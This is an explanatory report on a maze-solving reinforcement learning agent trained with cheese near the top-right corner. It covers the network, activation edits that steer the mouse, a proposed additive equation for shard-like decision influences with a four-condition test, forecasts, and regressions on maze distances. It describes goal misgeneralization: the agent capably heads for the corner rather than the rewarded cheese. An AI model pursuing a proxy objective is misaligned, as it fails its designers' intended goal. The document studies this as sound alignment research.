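# Testing whether decision influences add up in a maze-solving reinforcement learning agent

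## The maze, the network and its two tendencies

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into probabilities over actions. In most current work the policy is a neural network. Its designers do not specify its behaviour in advance, and they often cannot predict what it will do in situations that did not occur in training.

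The agent is a mouse in a computer-drawn maze. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to steer the mouse to a piece of cheese that was always in or near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, one of these networks shows two tendencies. In some mazes it steers the mouse to the cheese, and in others it steers the mouse to the top-right region instead. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, weakened, redirected and combined these tendencies by altering the numbers inside that network while it ran. Their experiments bear on shard theory, which holds that training leaves a network with several learned influences on its decisions, each strong in some contexts and weak or inactive in others. The maze agent can help test whether such influences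 simply add up.

### The maze

The maze comes from Procgen, a suite of sixteen simple video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. A program generates each game's levels at random, because agents that train on a few fixed levels tend to memorise them. In Maze, a mouse can move up, down, left or right through a maze that contains one piece of cheese.

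Kruskal's algorithm lays out the walls. It starts with every cell closed off, goes through the walls between cells in random order, and removes a wall only if the cells on its two sides are not yet connected. Every cell ends up reachable and no loops form, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares. Much of the later measurement depends on this.

Mazes range from 3 by 3 squares to 25 by 25. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later study of the same network, adds that side lengths are always odd and that the bottom-left and top-right corners are always open. The mouse starts at the bottom left. When a maze is smaller than 25 by 25, walls fill the rest of the grid, so the maze's top-right corner is not the top-right corner of the picture.

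At each step the network receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image of the whole maze, including the mouse and the cheese. The current image contains everything needed to work out the best move, as *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) points out. The mouse has 500 steps to reach the cheese.

### Training with the cheese in one region

Reaching the cheese ends the run and earns a reward of 10. Nothing else earns a reward, including reaching the corner. Langosco and colleagues trained the network with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm that requires it to output both a policy and an estimate of the reward still to come. The algorithm lets the network play for 256 steps in many mazes at once, then compares what followed each action with the estimate. It adjusts the network slightly to make actions that turned out better than estimated more probable and the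 others less probable. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.999, so cheese fifty steps away is worth about 9.5.

Every network trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes. This is a large set, since Cobbe and colleagues had found that agents strongly overfit small sets of levels and can need as many as 10,000 to perform as well on new levels as on the ones they trained on.

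In the basic version of the experiment, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. Langosco and colleagues then widened the region where it could appear. Mini and colleagues count fifteen resulting networks, numbered 1 to 15. Network n was trained with the cheese on a random free square among the top-right n by n squares. (The caption of the original plot gives sizes up to 16.) Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network with n = 5.

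With n = 1, the cheese is always in the corner, so training can't distinguish going to the corner from going to the cheese. With n = 5, a mouse that walks to the corner square and stops will often miss cheese a few squares away, so training rewards both reaching the region and responding to the cheese once there. In 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 mazes, the region covers the whole maze. If the twelve odd sizes are equally common, the cheese could therefore be anywhere in about one training maze in six, though never many squares from the corner.

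### Inside the network

The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its design follows IMPALA, an earlier reinforcement learning architecture, but omits the recurrent part that would carry information from one step to the next. Because the network has no memory, it gives the same action probabilities whenever the mouse is on the same square of the same maze, whatever route it took to get there.

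A convolution slides a small grid of weights across an image and computes a weighted sum of the numbers under it at each position. Because the weights are the same everywhere, a pattern that produces a high value in one place will generally do so in another. Each set of weights produces one grid of outputs, called a channel, and a layer has many channels. The numbers in these grids are called activations. The network computes new activations for every image, but its parameters, which include the weights, stay fixed after training.

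Two other operations recur. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without such a step, a stack of convolutions would amount to one big weighted sum. A residual addition adds the input of a group of layers to the group's output, so the group supplies a correction to its input. This lets information bypass those layers. For example, the next ReLU sets a negative activation to zero, but the addition still carries the original value forward.

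These pieces make up three larger units, the IMPALA blocks, each built in the same way:

1. a convolution;
2. a pooling step, which keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood and halves the side of the grid;
3. two residual blocks, each running ReLU, convolution, ReLU, convolution and then a residual addition.

Each block therefore has five convolutions, for a total of 15. After the third block, the network flattens its grids into one long list and passes it through fully connected layers, in which every output can depend on every input. The last of these layers produces the value estimate and, separately, a score called a logit for each possible output of the policy. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. There are 15 logits because all Procgen games share one set of 15 controls. In Maze, several controls have the same effect, which leaves five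 distinct actions: the four moves and doing nothing.

Mini and colleagues intervened at one place, directly after the first residual block of the second IMPALA block. By then, two rounds of pooling have shrunk the grid from 64 by 64 to 16 by 16. The layer has 128 channels of that size, so it has 128 × 16 × 16 = 32,768 activations. Eight of the fifteen convolutions come before this point and seven after it.

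The channels still form a coarse map of the maze. Along each side, 25 game squares map onto 16 positions, or about one and a half squares per position. Because a convolution combines neighbouring values, an activation in the middle of the network depends only on the part of the image around it. A change to one activation at this layer therefore corresponds to a rough location in the maze, and nearly half of the convolutions come after this layer.

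### What happens when the cheese moves

During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues placed it on random squares instead, the mouse ignored it and went to the upper right, though it still navigated unfamiliar mazes without trouble. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new environment still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to optimise something other than the reward it was trained on. The training reward is the intended objective, and the objective that the agent's behaviour seems to serve is the behavioural objective.

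In a failure of capability, by contrast, an agent does nothing sensible at all. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a practical reason for distinguishing the two. Suppose an agent plans with an internal model of how the world responds to its actions. Improving that model should reduce failures of capability, but if the agent is planning toward the wrong goal, the improvement may only help it reach that goal more efficiently.

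Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal test. It compares two explanations of an observed path:

P(path | agent) = sum over goals R of P(path | R) × prior(R)

P(path | device) = sum over devices d of P(path | d) × prior(d)

A "device" is a policy without a goal, such as a fixed table of reactions to whatever lies directly ahead. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward is low and the policy's behaviour is, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. Langosco and colleagues tested this on paths of known kinds in a small grid world, where the calculation is feasible. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation (lower is a better fit), which gave a 0.9999 probability of goal-directedness. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the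 values were 72 and 69, and the probability was 0.07. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. For the maze networks, the diagnosis is based on observing where the mouse goes, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives might fit the same behaviour.

More varied training weakens the effect. In CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level, placing it at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the outcome. Widening the region where the cheese can appear adds variety more mildly, and Langosco and colleagues were somewhat surprised by how little it did at first. Performance with the cheese anywhere in the maze improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) changes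 the training objective instead. It shows theoretically that goal misgeneralization can survive training that approximately maximises average reward, but not training that approximately minimises the worst-case regret, which is the gap between the reward an agent earns and the best it could have earned.

The n = 5 network shows what such a partial remedy can leave behind. Mini and colleagues display its path in four mazes with the cheese outside the training region. In two of them the mouse walks off to the top-right corner and leaves the cheese where it is; in the other two it goes to the cheese. The parameters are the same throughout, and only the maze differs. The tendency to head for the top-right region whether or not the cheese is there will go by the name of the corner pull. (In some mazes the mouse ends up at neither place.)

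In many mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the mouse's route doesn't show which tendency is stronger. In the others, the paths to the cheese and to the corner start out the same and then split at the decision square. Because the maze has no loops, the paths never meet again, and the two tendencies conflict only at that square. Mini and colleagues ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes, then excluded those without a decision square and those with the cheese inside the top-right 5 by 5 area. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time.

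That figure does not fit well with the definition of goal misgeneralization, which compares the intended objective with one substitute. "Go to the corner" describes the n = 1 network reasonably well. For n = 5, it would be wrong in most of these mazes, and "go to the cheese" would be wrong in more than a quarter of them. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context. A success rate alone cannot establish this interpretation of the behaviour, since a mouse that chose randomly at every fork, with unequal probabilities, could produce the same percentage.

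### Reading a vector-field plot

A single run shows one path, and some of its turns are luck, because the agent draws each action at random from the policy's probabilities. Mini and colleagues therefore place the mouse on every free square of a maze in turn, run the network once for each, and draw the result as an arrow on that square. The arrow has two components:

x = P(right) − P(left)

y = P(up) − P(down)

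Suppose the policy on one square assigns probability 0.7 to right, 0.1 to left, 0.03 to up, 0.07 to down and 0.1 to doing nothing. Then x = 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and y = 0.03 − 0.07 = −0.04, so the arrow is fairly long and points right, tilted very slightly downward. Long arrows running through the corridors to the top right show the pull toward the corner, and arrows that turn toward the cheese from the surrounding squares show the pull toward the cheese. To show an intervention's effect, Mini and colleagues draw the field before and after it, with the difference between the two in a third panel.

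Each arrow reduces five probabilities to two numbers, which loses information. A very short arrow can mean that the policy does nothing on that square or that it splits evenly between opposite moves. The second case can arise at decision squares, where the two tendencies compete. If the cheese lies to the left and the corner path leads right, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 cancel to an arrow of length zero. For decision squares, Mini and colleagues also report the probabilities of the first step toward the cheese and the first step toward the corner, which distinguish an even split from standing still.

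## What an additive, context-dependent account predicts

Shard theory began as an account of human values. Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner proposed it before Turner led the work on the maze agent, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI summarises it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). Pope and Turner hold that values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, and that rewarding experiences form them. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's response strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to go out with the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then have more influence in similar situations.

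*Operationalizing the definition of a shard* quotes Pope and Turner's definition of shards as "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". For the maze agent, the reinforcement events are arrivals at cheese in the top-right region. When the mouse had to choose between heading for the cheese and heading for the corner during training, both were usually close by. In a statistical follow-up to the maze study, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner therefore suspect that the cheese influence is stronger the more a new maze resembles those situations.

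Turner has also claimed that training history should help predict which goals are active in a given situation, and that each goal consists of smaller circuits that researchers can manipulate separately. These claims don't specify how several active influences produce one decision. Pope and Turner compare the process to bidding for plans, while Peli and Alex write of coalitions whose "voting-power varies based on context". The two metaphors suggest different ways of combining influences, because the highest bid wins an auction outright, whereas votes add up. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a 2024 study of the same network, notes that the precise definition of a shard is still unclear.

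### A testable equation

Voting suggests a weighted sum. The following equation is this report's own formalization; a search of the writing on shard theory found no published version of it.

logit(a, s) = sum over influences i of g_i(s) × f_i(a, s)

Here s is the situation, meaning the maze and the mouse's square in it, and a is an action. f_i(a, s) is the amount by which influence i raises or lowers the action's score when fully active. The gate g_i(s) scales the influence according to the situation, and a gate of 0 turns it off.

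*Operationalizing the definition of a shard* proposes a different formalization, which groups the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a network's parameters and calls each recurring direction of change a shard. This could show which parts of a network have a common origin in training, but not how those parts combine in a decision.

Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. The total cancels when one probability is divided by another, which leaves a simple rule for any two outputs:

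log(P(a) / P(b)) = logit(a) − logit(b)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a over b. Suppose that at a decision square the fully active cheese influence favours the step toward the cheese by 2, and the corner pull favours the other step by 1. If the corner gate is held at 1 and the cheese gate is g, the log-odds of the cheese step over the corner step are 2g − 1.

With g = 1, the log-odds are 2 − 1 = 1, so the mouse takes the cheese path 73% of the time. With g = 0.25, the log-odds are 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and this falls to 38%. Both percentages exclude the other actions. The mouse's usual choice reverses even though the corner pull is unchanged and the cheese influence still favours the cheese.

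### Why the equation needs restrictions

As it stands, the equation fits any network that gives every action a probability above zero. We can define a single influence with its gate set to 1 and f(a, s) = log P(a | s). The softmax of those logits gives exactly the original probabilities, so the equation redescribes the network without explaining anything.

Naming two influences does not help by itself, because one could choose any function for the cheese term and define the corner term as whatever remains of the logit. Even the split between a gate and its term is arbitrary, since doubling one and halving the other leaves the product unchanged. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem with steering vectors, which are differences between two sets of activations that researchers add to or subtract from later activations to change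 behaviour. Behavioural tests on language models do not single out one such vector, even across varied prompts, and the paper concludes that researchers also need structural constraints.

Four restrictions give the equation content:

1. There are only a few influences, and the researcher names them in advance.
2. Each term has limited inputs. The corner term, for instance, may depend on the walls and the mouse's square but not on the cheese.
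3. Each gate follows one rule across mazes, so a rule fitted to some mazes has to predict behaviour in others.
4. Changing one influence leaves the other's contribution, its gate times its term, unchanged.

The fourth restriction matters most because it connects the equation to experiments inside the network. If an edit weakens only the cheese influence, the corner pull should contribute the same amount to the log-odds as before. The restriction fails if the cheese gate responds to the strength of the corner pull. The influences would then still depend on context, but their effects would no longer add up.

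A network does not have to keep its influences separate in this way. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis, describes an agent trained on Heist, a Procgen game where the agent collects keys in order before reaching a gem. Several objects share the same channels, and the level of activation helps determine which object the agent heads for. Adding one constant to every activation in a layer could switch the agent's target from the blue key to the green one. In such a network, an edit aimed at one target may well change the influence of the others.

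### Four places where effects might add

"Additive" can refer to activations, logits, log-odds or probabilities, and effects that add in one of these need not add in the next.

Adding two steering vectors to the same layer changes its activations by exactly their sum. This follows from how the researcher made the edit, so it isn't evidence about the network. The later layers can still respond non-additively because they contain ReLUs. For example, if a ReLU's input is −1 and two edits each add 1 to it, either edit alone raises the input to 0 and leaves the output at 0, but both together raise the input to 1 and the output to 1.

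Logits are the quantities in the equation, but their absolute level has no effect on behaviour. If two edits together raise every logit by an extra 5, the logits fail the test of additivity while all the probabilities stay as they would have been without the extra 5. Log-odds remove this problem, because anything common to both logits cancels in the subtraction. (In the maze agent, log-odds between actions that pool several outputs need not add even where the logits do.)

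Probabilities are the easiest measure to read but the most misleading for testing additivity. Starting from an even choice, an edit that adds 1 to the log-odds raises the probability from 50% to 73%, a gain of 23 percentage points. Two such edits add 2 to the log-odds and raise the probability to 88%, a gain of 38 points rather than 46. The effects add exactly in log-odds, but in percentages the edits seem to interfere with each other. This distortion is larger near 0% or 100%.

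### The four-condition test

Suppose edit A weakens the cheese influence and edit B strengthens the corner pull. The test measures the log-odds L of cheese over corner at the same square of the same maze under four conditions: with neither edit, with A, with B and with both. The interaction contrast is the joint effect minus the two separate effects:

contrast = (L_both − L_neither) − (L_A − L_neither) − (L_B − L_neither)

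= L_both − L_A − L_B + L_neither

Write C for the cheese contribution and K for the corner contribution, so that L_neither = C − K. If A changes only C, to C′, and B changes only K, to K′, the contrast is

(C′ − K′) − (C′ − K) − (C − K′) + (C − K) = 0

Every term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the terms cancel. They cancel whatever the values of the gates, provided that editing one influence does not change the other's gate. The contrast therefore tests whether the influences add up within one situation. Testing context-dependence requires comparing situations. The same edit to the cheese influence should shift the log-odds more in mazes where the cheese gate is high than in mazes where it is low.

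Suppose edit A reduces the cheese contribution from 2 to 0.5 and edit B raises the corner contribution from 1 to 3. The log-odds are 1 with neither edit, −0.5 with A, −1 with B and −2.5 with both, so the contrast is −2.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 0. If strengthening the corner pull also halves the cheese gate, the log-odds become −2 with B and −2.75 with both, and the contrast is 0.75.

A contrast away from zero may mean that the influences interact inside the network, or that an edit changed more than its intended target. The test cannot distinguish these explanations because it assumes both clean edits and additive influences. A contrast near zero is weak evidence of additivity if the edits barely move the log-odds, because most smooth functions are close to additive over small changes. Averaging over many mazes can also hide nonzero contrasts, since positive values in some mazes can cancel negative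 values in others. Interpreting the mean therefore requires the individual values, or at least their spread.

### What other decision rules predict

The same numerical case shows what two of the main alternatives predict. In the first, a switch, the stronger influence alone decides. In the second, the network averages the probabilities of two complete policies, here with equal weight. The cheese policy takes the cheese step with log-odds C, and the corner policy takes it with log-odds −K. The table gives the probability of the cheese step under each condition. All the values are calculated from the invented numbers above.

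| Decision rule | Neither | A | B | Both | Contrast in log-odds | Contrast in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influences add | 73.1% | 37.8% | 26.9% | 7.6% | 0 | +16 points |
| Strongest influence wins | 88.1% | 26.9% | 4.7% | 4.7% | +3 | +61 points |
| Probabilities are averaged | 57.5% | 44.6% | 46.4% | 33.5% | −0.02 | 0 |

With a switch, either edit alone is enough to make the corner pull determine the decision. Once B has done so, A changes nothing, so the contrast is large. But this requires edits strong enough to cross the changeover point. If the cheese contribution falls only from 4 to 3 while the corner contribution rises from 1 to 2, the cheese influence determines the decision under all four conditions and the contrast is zero, just as under addition. A better check in that case is to edit only the weaker influence, which changes the log-odds if the influences add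 but not if there is a switch.

Averaging is harder to distinguish from addition. Its contrast is zero in probability and, in this example, nearly zero in log-odds too, because the averaged probabilities all lie between 33% and 58%, where the two scales are almost proportional. More extreme edits make averaging easier to distinguish from addition. If A lowers the cheese policy's probability of taking the cheese step from 98% to 2%, and B lowers the corner policy's from 50% to 2%, the log-odds contrast under averaging is about −1.8. In the table's example, the cheese policy alone takes the cheese step 88% of the time and has half the weight, so strengthening the corner pull can't bring the overall probability below 44% under averaging, but can bring it arbitrarily close to zero under addition.

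In a different kind of rival account, the agent has a fixed utility function with time discounting. It assigns one fixed value to the cheese and another to the corner, and reduces each by a constant factor for every step needed to get there. Peli and Alex point out that only the number of steps along the corridors should then matter. Two mazes with the same step counts should produce almost the same choice, even if the cheese is much closer in a straight line in one of them. Their regressions are evidence against this simple version, though the evidence is less certain for some kinds of straight-line distance than for others.

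The four-condition test would not necessarily rule out such an agent. Suppose it chooses with some randomness, so that the log-odds are proportional to the difference between the two discounted values:

log-odds = b × (V_cheese × d^m − V_corner × d^n)

Here d is the discount factor per step, m and n are the numbers of steps to the cheese and to the corner, and b determines how consistently the agent picks the better option. This expression is itself a sum of two gated influences, with d^m and d^n as the gates, so editing V_cheese and V_corner separately gives a contrast of exactly zero. A zero contrast could therefore support shard theory's picture and a simple utility function equally well. The two differ in which features of the maze the gates depend on. With the training discount of 0.999, the cheese gate would fall only from 0.99 at ten steps to 0.95 at fifty, so distance would hardly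 affect the choice unless the agent had learned a steeper discount.

Peli and Alex do not rule out a more sophisticated utility function. In their example, the agent gets more utility each turn the closer it is to the top-right corner, gets a constant amount while on the cheese's square, discounts the future, and does not know that reaching the cheese ends the game. They doubt that this function would predict the agent's choices well, but think it should be tested fairly. They also suspect that the agent's priorities shift as it moves through a single maze, which no fixed utility over the cheese and the corner would produce. Vector-field plots can show such shifts because they cover every square, while data from decision squares capture only one moment in each maze.

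### Forecasts made before publication

Turner's team asked readers for forecasts after finishing the first phase of experiments but before publishing the results. Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, promised in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to share the results whether or not they matched his expectations. The team members had recorded their own predictions during the project. Four readers estimated the probability that the team would conclude that the policy contains at least two sub-policies "in combination", one roughly pursuing the cheese and the other the corner. One of them had already talked with the team about its results. A fifth set of answers, undated and apparently later, appears in its own column.

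| Question | Probabilities given | Later reply |
|---|---|---|
| The team will conclude that there are at least two sub-policies "in combination" | 60%, 60%, 65%, 70% | 85% |
| Hand-editing at most 0.01% of activations will easily send the mouse to a range of places in at least 75% of mazes | 10%, 15%, 35%, 40% | 1% |
| Editing what the agent pursues will leave its general maze-solving ability intact | 12%, 25%, 30%, 60% | 80% |

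The sub-policy forecast was only partly correct. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has several goals, but in their first account of the results they denied that these are simply some combination of getting the cheese and going to the top-right region. They had expected to find those two goals, and for a time they dismissed mazes that fit neither goal as exceptions. They still believe the agent has some kind of top-right goal, but describe its goals as richer than those two.

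The question was also a poor test of additivity. It asked what the team would conclude rather than what they would measure, and one reader answered only "conclude what you want". Both a switch and an average of two policies would also count as a "combination". Several readers predicted something close to a switch. One expected the mouse to head for the cheese within about five squares and for the top right otherwise, and another expected a distance threshold beyond which other heuristics would have more influence. But Peli and Alex found that the effect of distance varied fairly smoothly, which fits a gradual gate better than a sharp cutoff.

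Most readers underestimated how small a successful edit could be. Mini and colleagues could often attract the mouse to a chosen place by setting a single activation to a large positive value. One activation is about 0.003% of the layer's total, well under the strictest limit in the question. It is less clear whether the edit met the rest of the forecast, because it worked reliably for targets in the upper right but less so elsewhere, and the team had not yet measured its success across mazes. Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) later reported in *Paper: Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* that editing all the cheese-tracking channels succeeded more often than editing one, and that steering becomes harder the farther the target lies from the path to the top-right corner.

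One reader objected to giving forecasts as bare probabilities, because a forecaster can then explain away a miss. With a forecast like "if this assumption holds, I expect that result", a miss counts against the assumption. Most of the maze forecasts didn't state an assumption, so they show how surprising the results were but not which view of the network the results count against.

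## Which features of a maze decide between cheese and corner

The mouse could reach the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes by choosing at random with the same odds in each, but then no measurement of a maze would help predict the outcome. Mini and colleagues therefore tried to predict the outcome from distances within each maze. Peli and Alex describe the same analysis more fully in their statistical follow-up.

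### Logistic regression

Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a set of numbers. Here the outcome is whether the mouse reaches the cheese, and the numbers x1, x2 and so on are distances. If P is the probability of reaching the cheese, the model is

log(P / (1 − P)) = b0 + b1 × x1 + b2 × x2 + b3 × x3

The left-hand side is the log-odds of reaching the cheese. Each coefficient b is how much the log-odds change when its distance grows by one unit, so a negative coefficient means that the agent is less likely to reach the cheese when that distance is longer. The model is additive in log-odds, meaning that an extra unit of one distance has the same effect on the log-odds whatever the other distances are. It adds up the effects of maze features, whereas the equation for shards adds up influences inside the network.

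A fitting algorithm finds the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable. The team used L1 regularization, which subtracts a penalty proportional to |b1| + |b2| + |b3| from the quantity that the algorithm maximises. A distance gets a nonzero coefficient only if including it improves the fit by more than it increases the penalty. The fitted model predicts "cheese" whenever P is above 50%. Its accuracy is the share of correct predictions on a random 20% of the sampled mazes, held out from fitting, averaged over many random splits.

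### Eleven candidate distances

The regressions use the same 5,239 mazes that gave the 71.4% figure. (Peli and Alex give the same number but mention only the removal of mazes without a decision square, not of those with cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 area.)

The team measured the distance between five pairs of places, both in steps along the corridors and in a straight line, which gave ten candidate features. Three pairs link the cheese to the decision square, the top-right square and the top-right 5 by 5 region. The other two link the decision square to the top-right square and to the top-right region. The eleventh candidate was the distance from the cheese to the bottom-left corner of the full 25 by 25 grid, which tests whether the position of the cheese in the picture is enough, whatever the size of the maze.

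Six of the eleven features are more accurate predictors than always guessing "cheese", which is right 71.4% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of each of the six when used alone, then its coefficients in two joint regressions.

| Distance | Accuracy alone | Coefficient with all six | Coefficient with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right region, straight line | 77.5% | +0.282 | |
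| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 77.3% | −2.522 | −1.405 |
| Cheese to decision square, straight line | 76.1% | −0.523 (see below) | −0.516 |
| Cheese to decision square, steps | 75.4% | −1.200 | −0.577 |
| Cheese to top-right region, steps | 73.5% | −0.003 | |
| Cheese to top-right square, steps | 73.2% | +1.142 | |

The other five features scored between 70.8% and 71.3%. Four of them are the distances from the decision square to the corner square or region, so the mouse's distance from the corner predicts nothing on its own. The fifth is the position of the cheese in the picture. Its failure to predict the choice suggests that the network responds to the corner of the maze, wherever that falls in the image.

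Each of the six successful distances has a negative coefficient when it is the only feature. In the joint regression, only three of these coefficients stay clearly negative, and Peli and Alex took those three distances to be the real influences.

### How much the three features explain

Accuracy is 82.4% with just these three features and 84.1% with all six. Always guessing "cheese" is wrong in 28.6% of mazes, while using the three features reduces this to 17.6%. Some of the remaining errors occur because the agent draws its actions at random, so even a perfect model of its probabilities would sometimes be wrong.

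The coefficients can't be effects per square of distance. The cheese in these mazes is at least five squares from the top-right square, so a coefficient of −1.405 per square would put the chance of reaching it at about 0.1% or less. The team must have rescaled the distances, most likely so that one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how much a distance typically varies between mazes. A rough calculation supports this. If the distances are in that unit and follow a bell curve, the three coefficients and the intercept of 1.355 imply that the mouse reaches the cheese about 71% of the time, which matches the data.

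On this reading, the mouse has a 79% chance of reaching the cheese in a maze where all three distances are average. If the cheese is one standard deviation farther from the corner, the chance falls to 49%. If it is instead one standard deviation farther from the decision square, the chance falls only to 69% when the distance is measured in steps, and to 70% when it is measured in a straight line. Peli and Alex warn against relying on the sizes of the coefficients, which vary between regressions, and trust their signs more.

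Removing one feature at a time gives a similar ranking:

| Feature removed | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | |
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 75.9% | 6.5 |
| Cheese to decision square, straight line | 81.7% | 0.7 |
| Cheese to decision square, steps | 81.9% | 0.5 |

The two smaller losses in accuracy are about 37 and 26 mazes out of 5,239. They are small partly because each of the two distances from the decision square to the cheese can substitute for the other. Removing both lowers accuracy to 77.3%.

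One reader was surprised that the distance from cheese to corner mattered so much, because convolutional layers apply the same weights everywhere in the image. Alex replied that the same argument would make it surprising that the mouse heads for the top right at all. The fully connected layers near the end of the network can treat each position differently, so the architecture doesn't rule out an effect of distance.

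### The abandoned fourth feature

The team's first analysis used four features to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. The team fitted it on 8,000 runs and tested it on another 2,000. It reached 83.3% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for always guessing "cheese". The fourth feature, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right 5 by 5 region, had a coefficient of +1.326, meaning the mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner.

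Turner's team had expected the opposite, because a decision square near the corner resembles those in training. When the feature was the only one in the regression, it had the expected negative sign but predicted no better than guessing. Peli and Alex eventually dismissed it as a statistical artefact because such variables help only when their sign is reversed, the gains from several of them don't add up, and the effects match no intuitive mechanism.

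Another reader had already proposed a mechanism, however. The farther the mouse has to walk to the corner, the less likely it is to go there, which makes the cheese more likely. The geometry of the maze supports this reading. Because the maze has no loops, any route from the cheese to the corner passes through the decision square:

steps(cheese, corner) = steps(cheese, decision square) + steps(decision square, corner)

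When Peli and Alex added the number of steps between the cheese and the corner to their three features, it received a coefficient of +1.099. This number is the sum of the steps from the decision square to the cheese and from the decision square to the corner. If the cheese stays 6 steps from the decision square, for example, the sum can rise from 26 to 36 only if the corner is 30 steps away instead of 20. Since the regression already included the steps to the cheese, the positive coefficient means that a longer walk to the corner made the agent more likely to go to the cheese.

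This would also explain why the gains don't add up. When Peli and Alex added the straight-line distance from the decision square to the region as a fifth feature, the coefficient of the total fell from 1.099 to 0.038, as one would expect if both features measure how far away the corner is. The signs may have reversed because both the corner and the cheese tend to be far from the decision square in large mazes, so the two effects can cancel unless the regression includes both distances.

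The abandoned feature may therefore reflect a corner pull that weakens with distance. The regressions do not establish this, because several distances are correlated and the effect could be divided among them differently. But a change in a coefficient's sign when other features are added is not by itself evidence of an artefact. If the effect is real, it counts against the prediction that decisions near the corner should favour the cheese.

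### The objection about correlated features

A reader of the first analysis warned that the coefficients of correlated features, and even their signs, can be misleading. If two distances are almost identical, raising one coefficient and lowering the other hardly changes the model's predictions. Chance differences between samples then determine how the effect is split between them.

The usual measure of this problem is the variance inflation factor (VIF):

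VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

A feature's variance inflation factor (VIF) is 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of its variation that the other features can predict. A VIF of 1 means no overlap, and the team treated values above 4 as a warning. Among the three final features, the distance from cheese to corner has a VIF of 1.05, so overlap barely affects its coefficient. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese have VIFs of 4.64 and 4.66. They correlate at 0.886, and 1 / (1 − 0.886²) is about 4.65, so nearly all of the inflation comes from their overlap with each other. This overlap makes each coefficient's standard error about 2.2 times as large as it would otherwise be.

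Collinearity is much worse among all six features. The straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner square and to the region around it have VIFs of about 108, because they measure nearly the same thing. Their coefficients have opposite signs in the first table, but this isn't evidence of two opposing effects.

Peli and Alex replied to the objection by checking whether the signs were stable. Mini and colleagues report that only the three chosen features kept the same sign across 2,000 random splits of the data. Peli and Alex also found the same pattern of sign changes in a second batch of 10,000 runs. They describe the whole procedure as non-rigorous, and the statistician they consulted knew of no rigorous method that would have been easy to apply.

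In the six-feature regression, Peli and Alex give the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese a coefficient of −0.523, while Mini and colleagues print +0.523. The missing minus sign is almost certainly a misprint, because the other values are identical and a positive coefficient would contradict the statement beside it that the feature's coefficient never changed sign.

The accounts also disagree about regressions on 200 random subsets of the variables, and this difference is harder to resolve. Peli and Alex say the coefficient of the distance from cheese to corner changed sign a few times, while Mini and colleagues say it never did. The two accounts may describe different runs, since Mini and colleagues specify subsets of the six successful variables and Peli and Alex may have drawn from all eleven. A few sign changes would not be surprising in subsets that also contain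 the distance to the region, which is nearly a duplicate. They would be weak evidence against the effect, since removing the distance from cheese to corner reduces accuracy the most, and that distance overlaps little with the other two final features.

### Mazes edited by hand

Correlations across random mazes can't show that a distance causes the choice. Large distances between cheese and corner occur only in large mazes, which differ from small ones in many other ways. How often the mouse reached the cheese also varied clearly but non-linearly with the offset from the corner, so a single coefficient is at best an approximation. The team therefore edited mazes to change one distance while keeping others fixed.

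In one comparison, they lengthened the corridor from the decision square to the cheese without moving either, so the straight-line distances stayed the same. The policy became far less likely to head for the cheese. Peli and Alex found that such edits reliably had this effect. Together with the regressions, this is fairly strong evidence that the number of steps to the cheese affects the decision, even though removing that feature lowers accuracy by only half a point.

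Two more mazes illustrate the effect of distance from the corner. In one, the mouse detours four squares for cheese on its way to the top right. In the other, the cheese is only two squares from the mouse's starting point in the bottom left, and the mouse ignores it. The ignored cheese is closer to the mouse both in steps and in a straight line, so distance from the mouse cannot explain the difference.

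Edits to the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese gave mixed results, and the team made fewer of them because they are harder to construct. Bringing the cheese closer without shortening the path to it requires a more winding corridor, and moving the cheese usually changes its distance from the corner as well.

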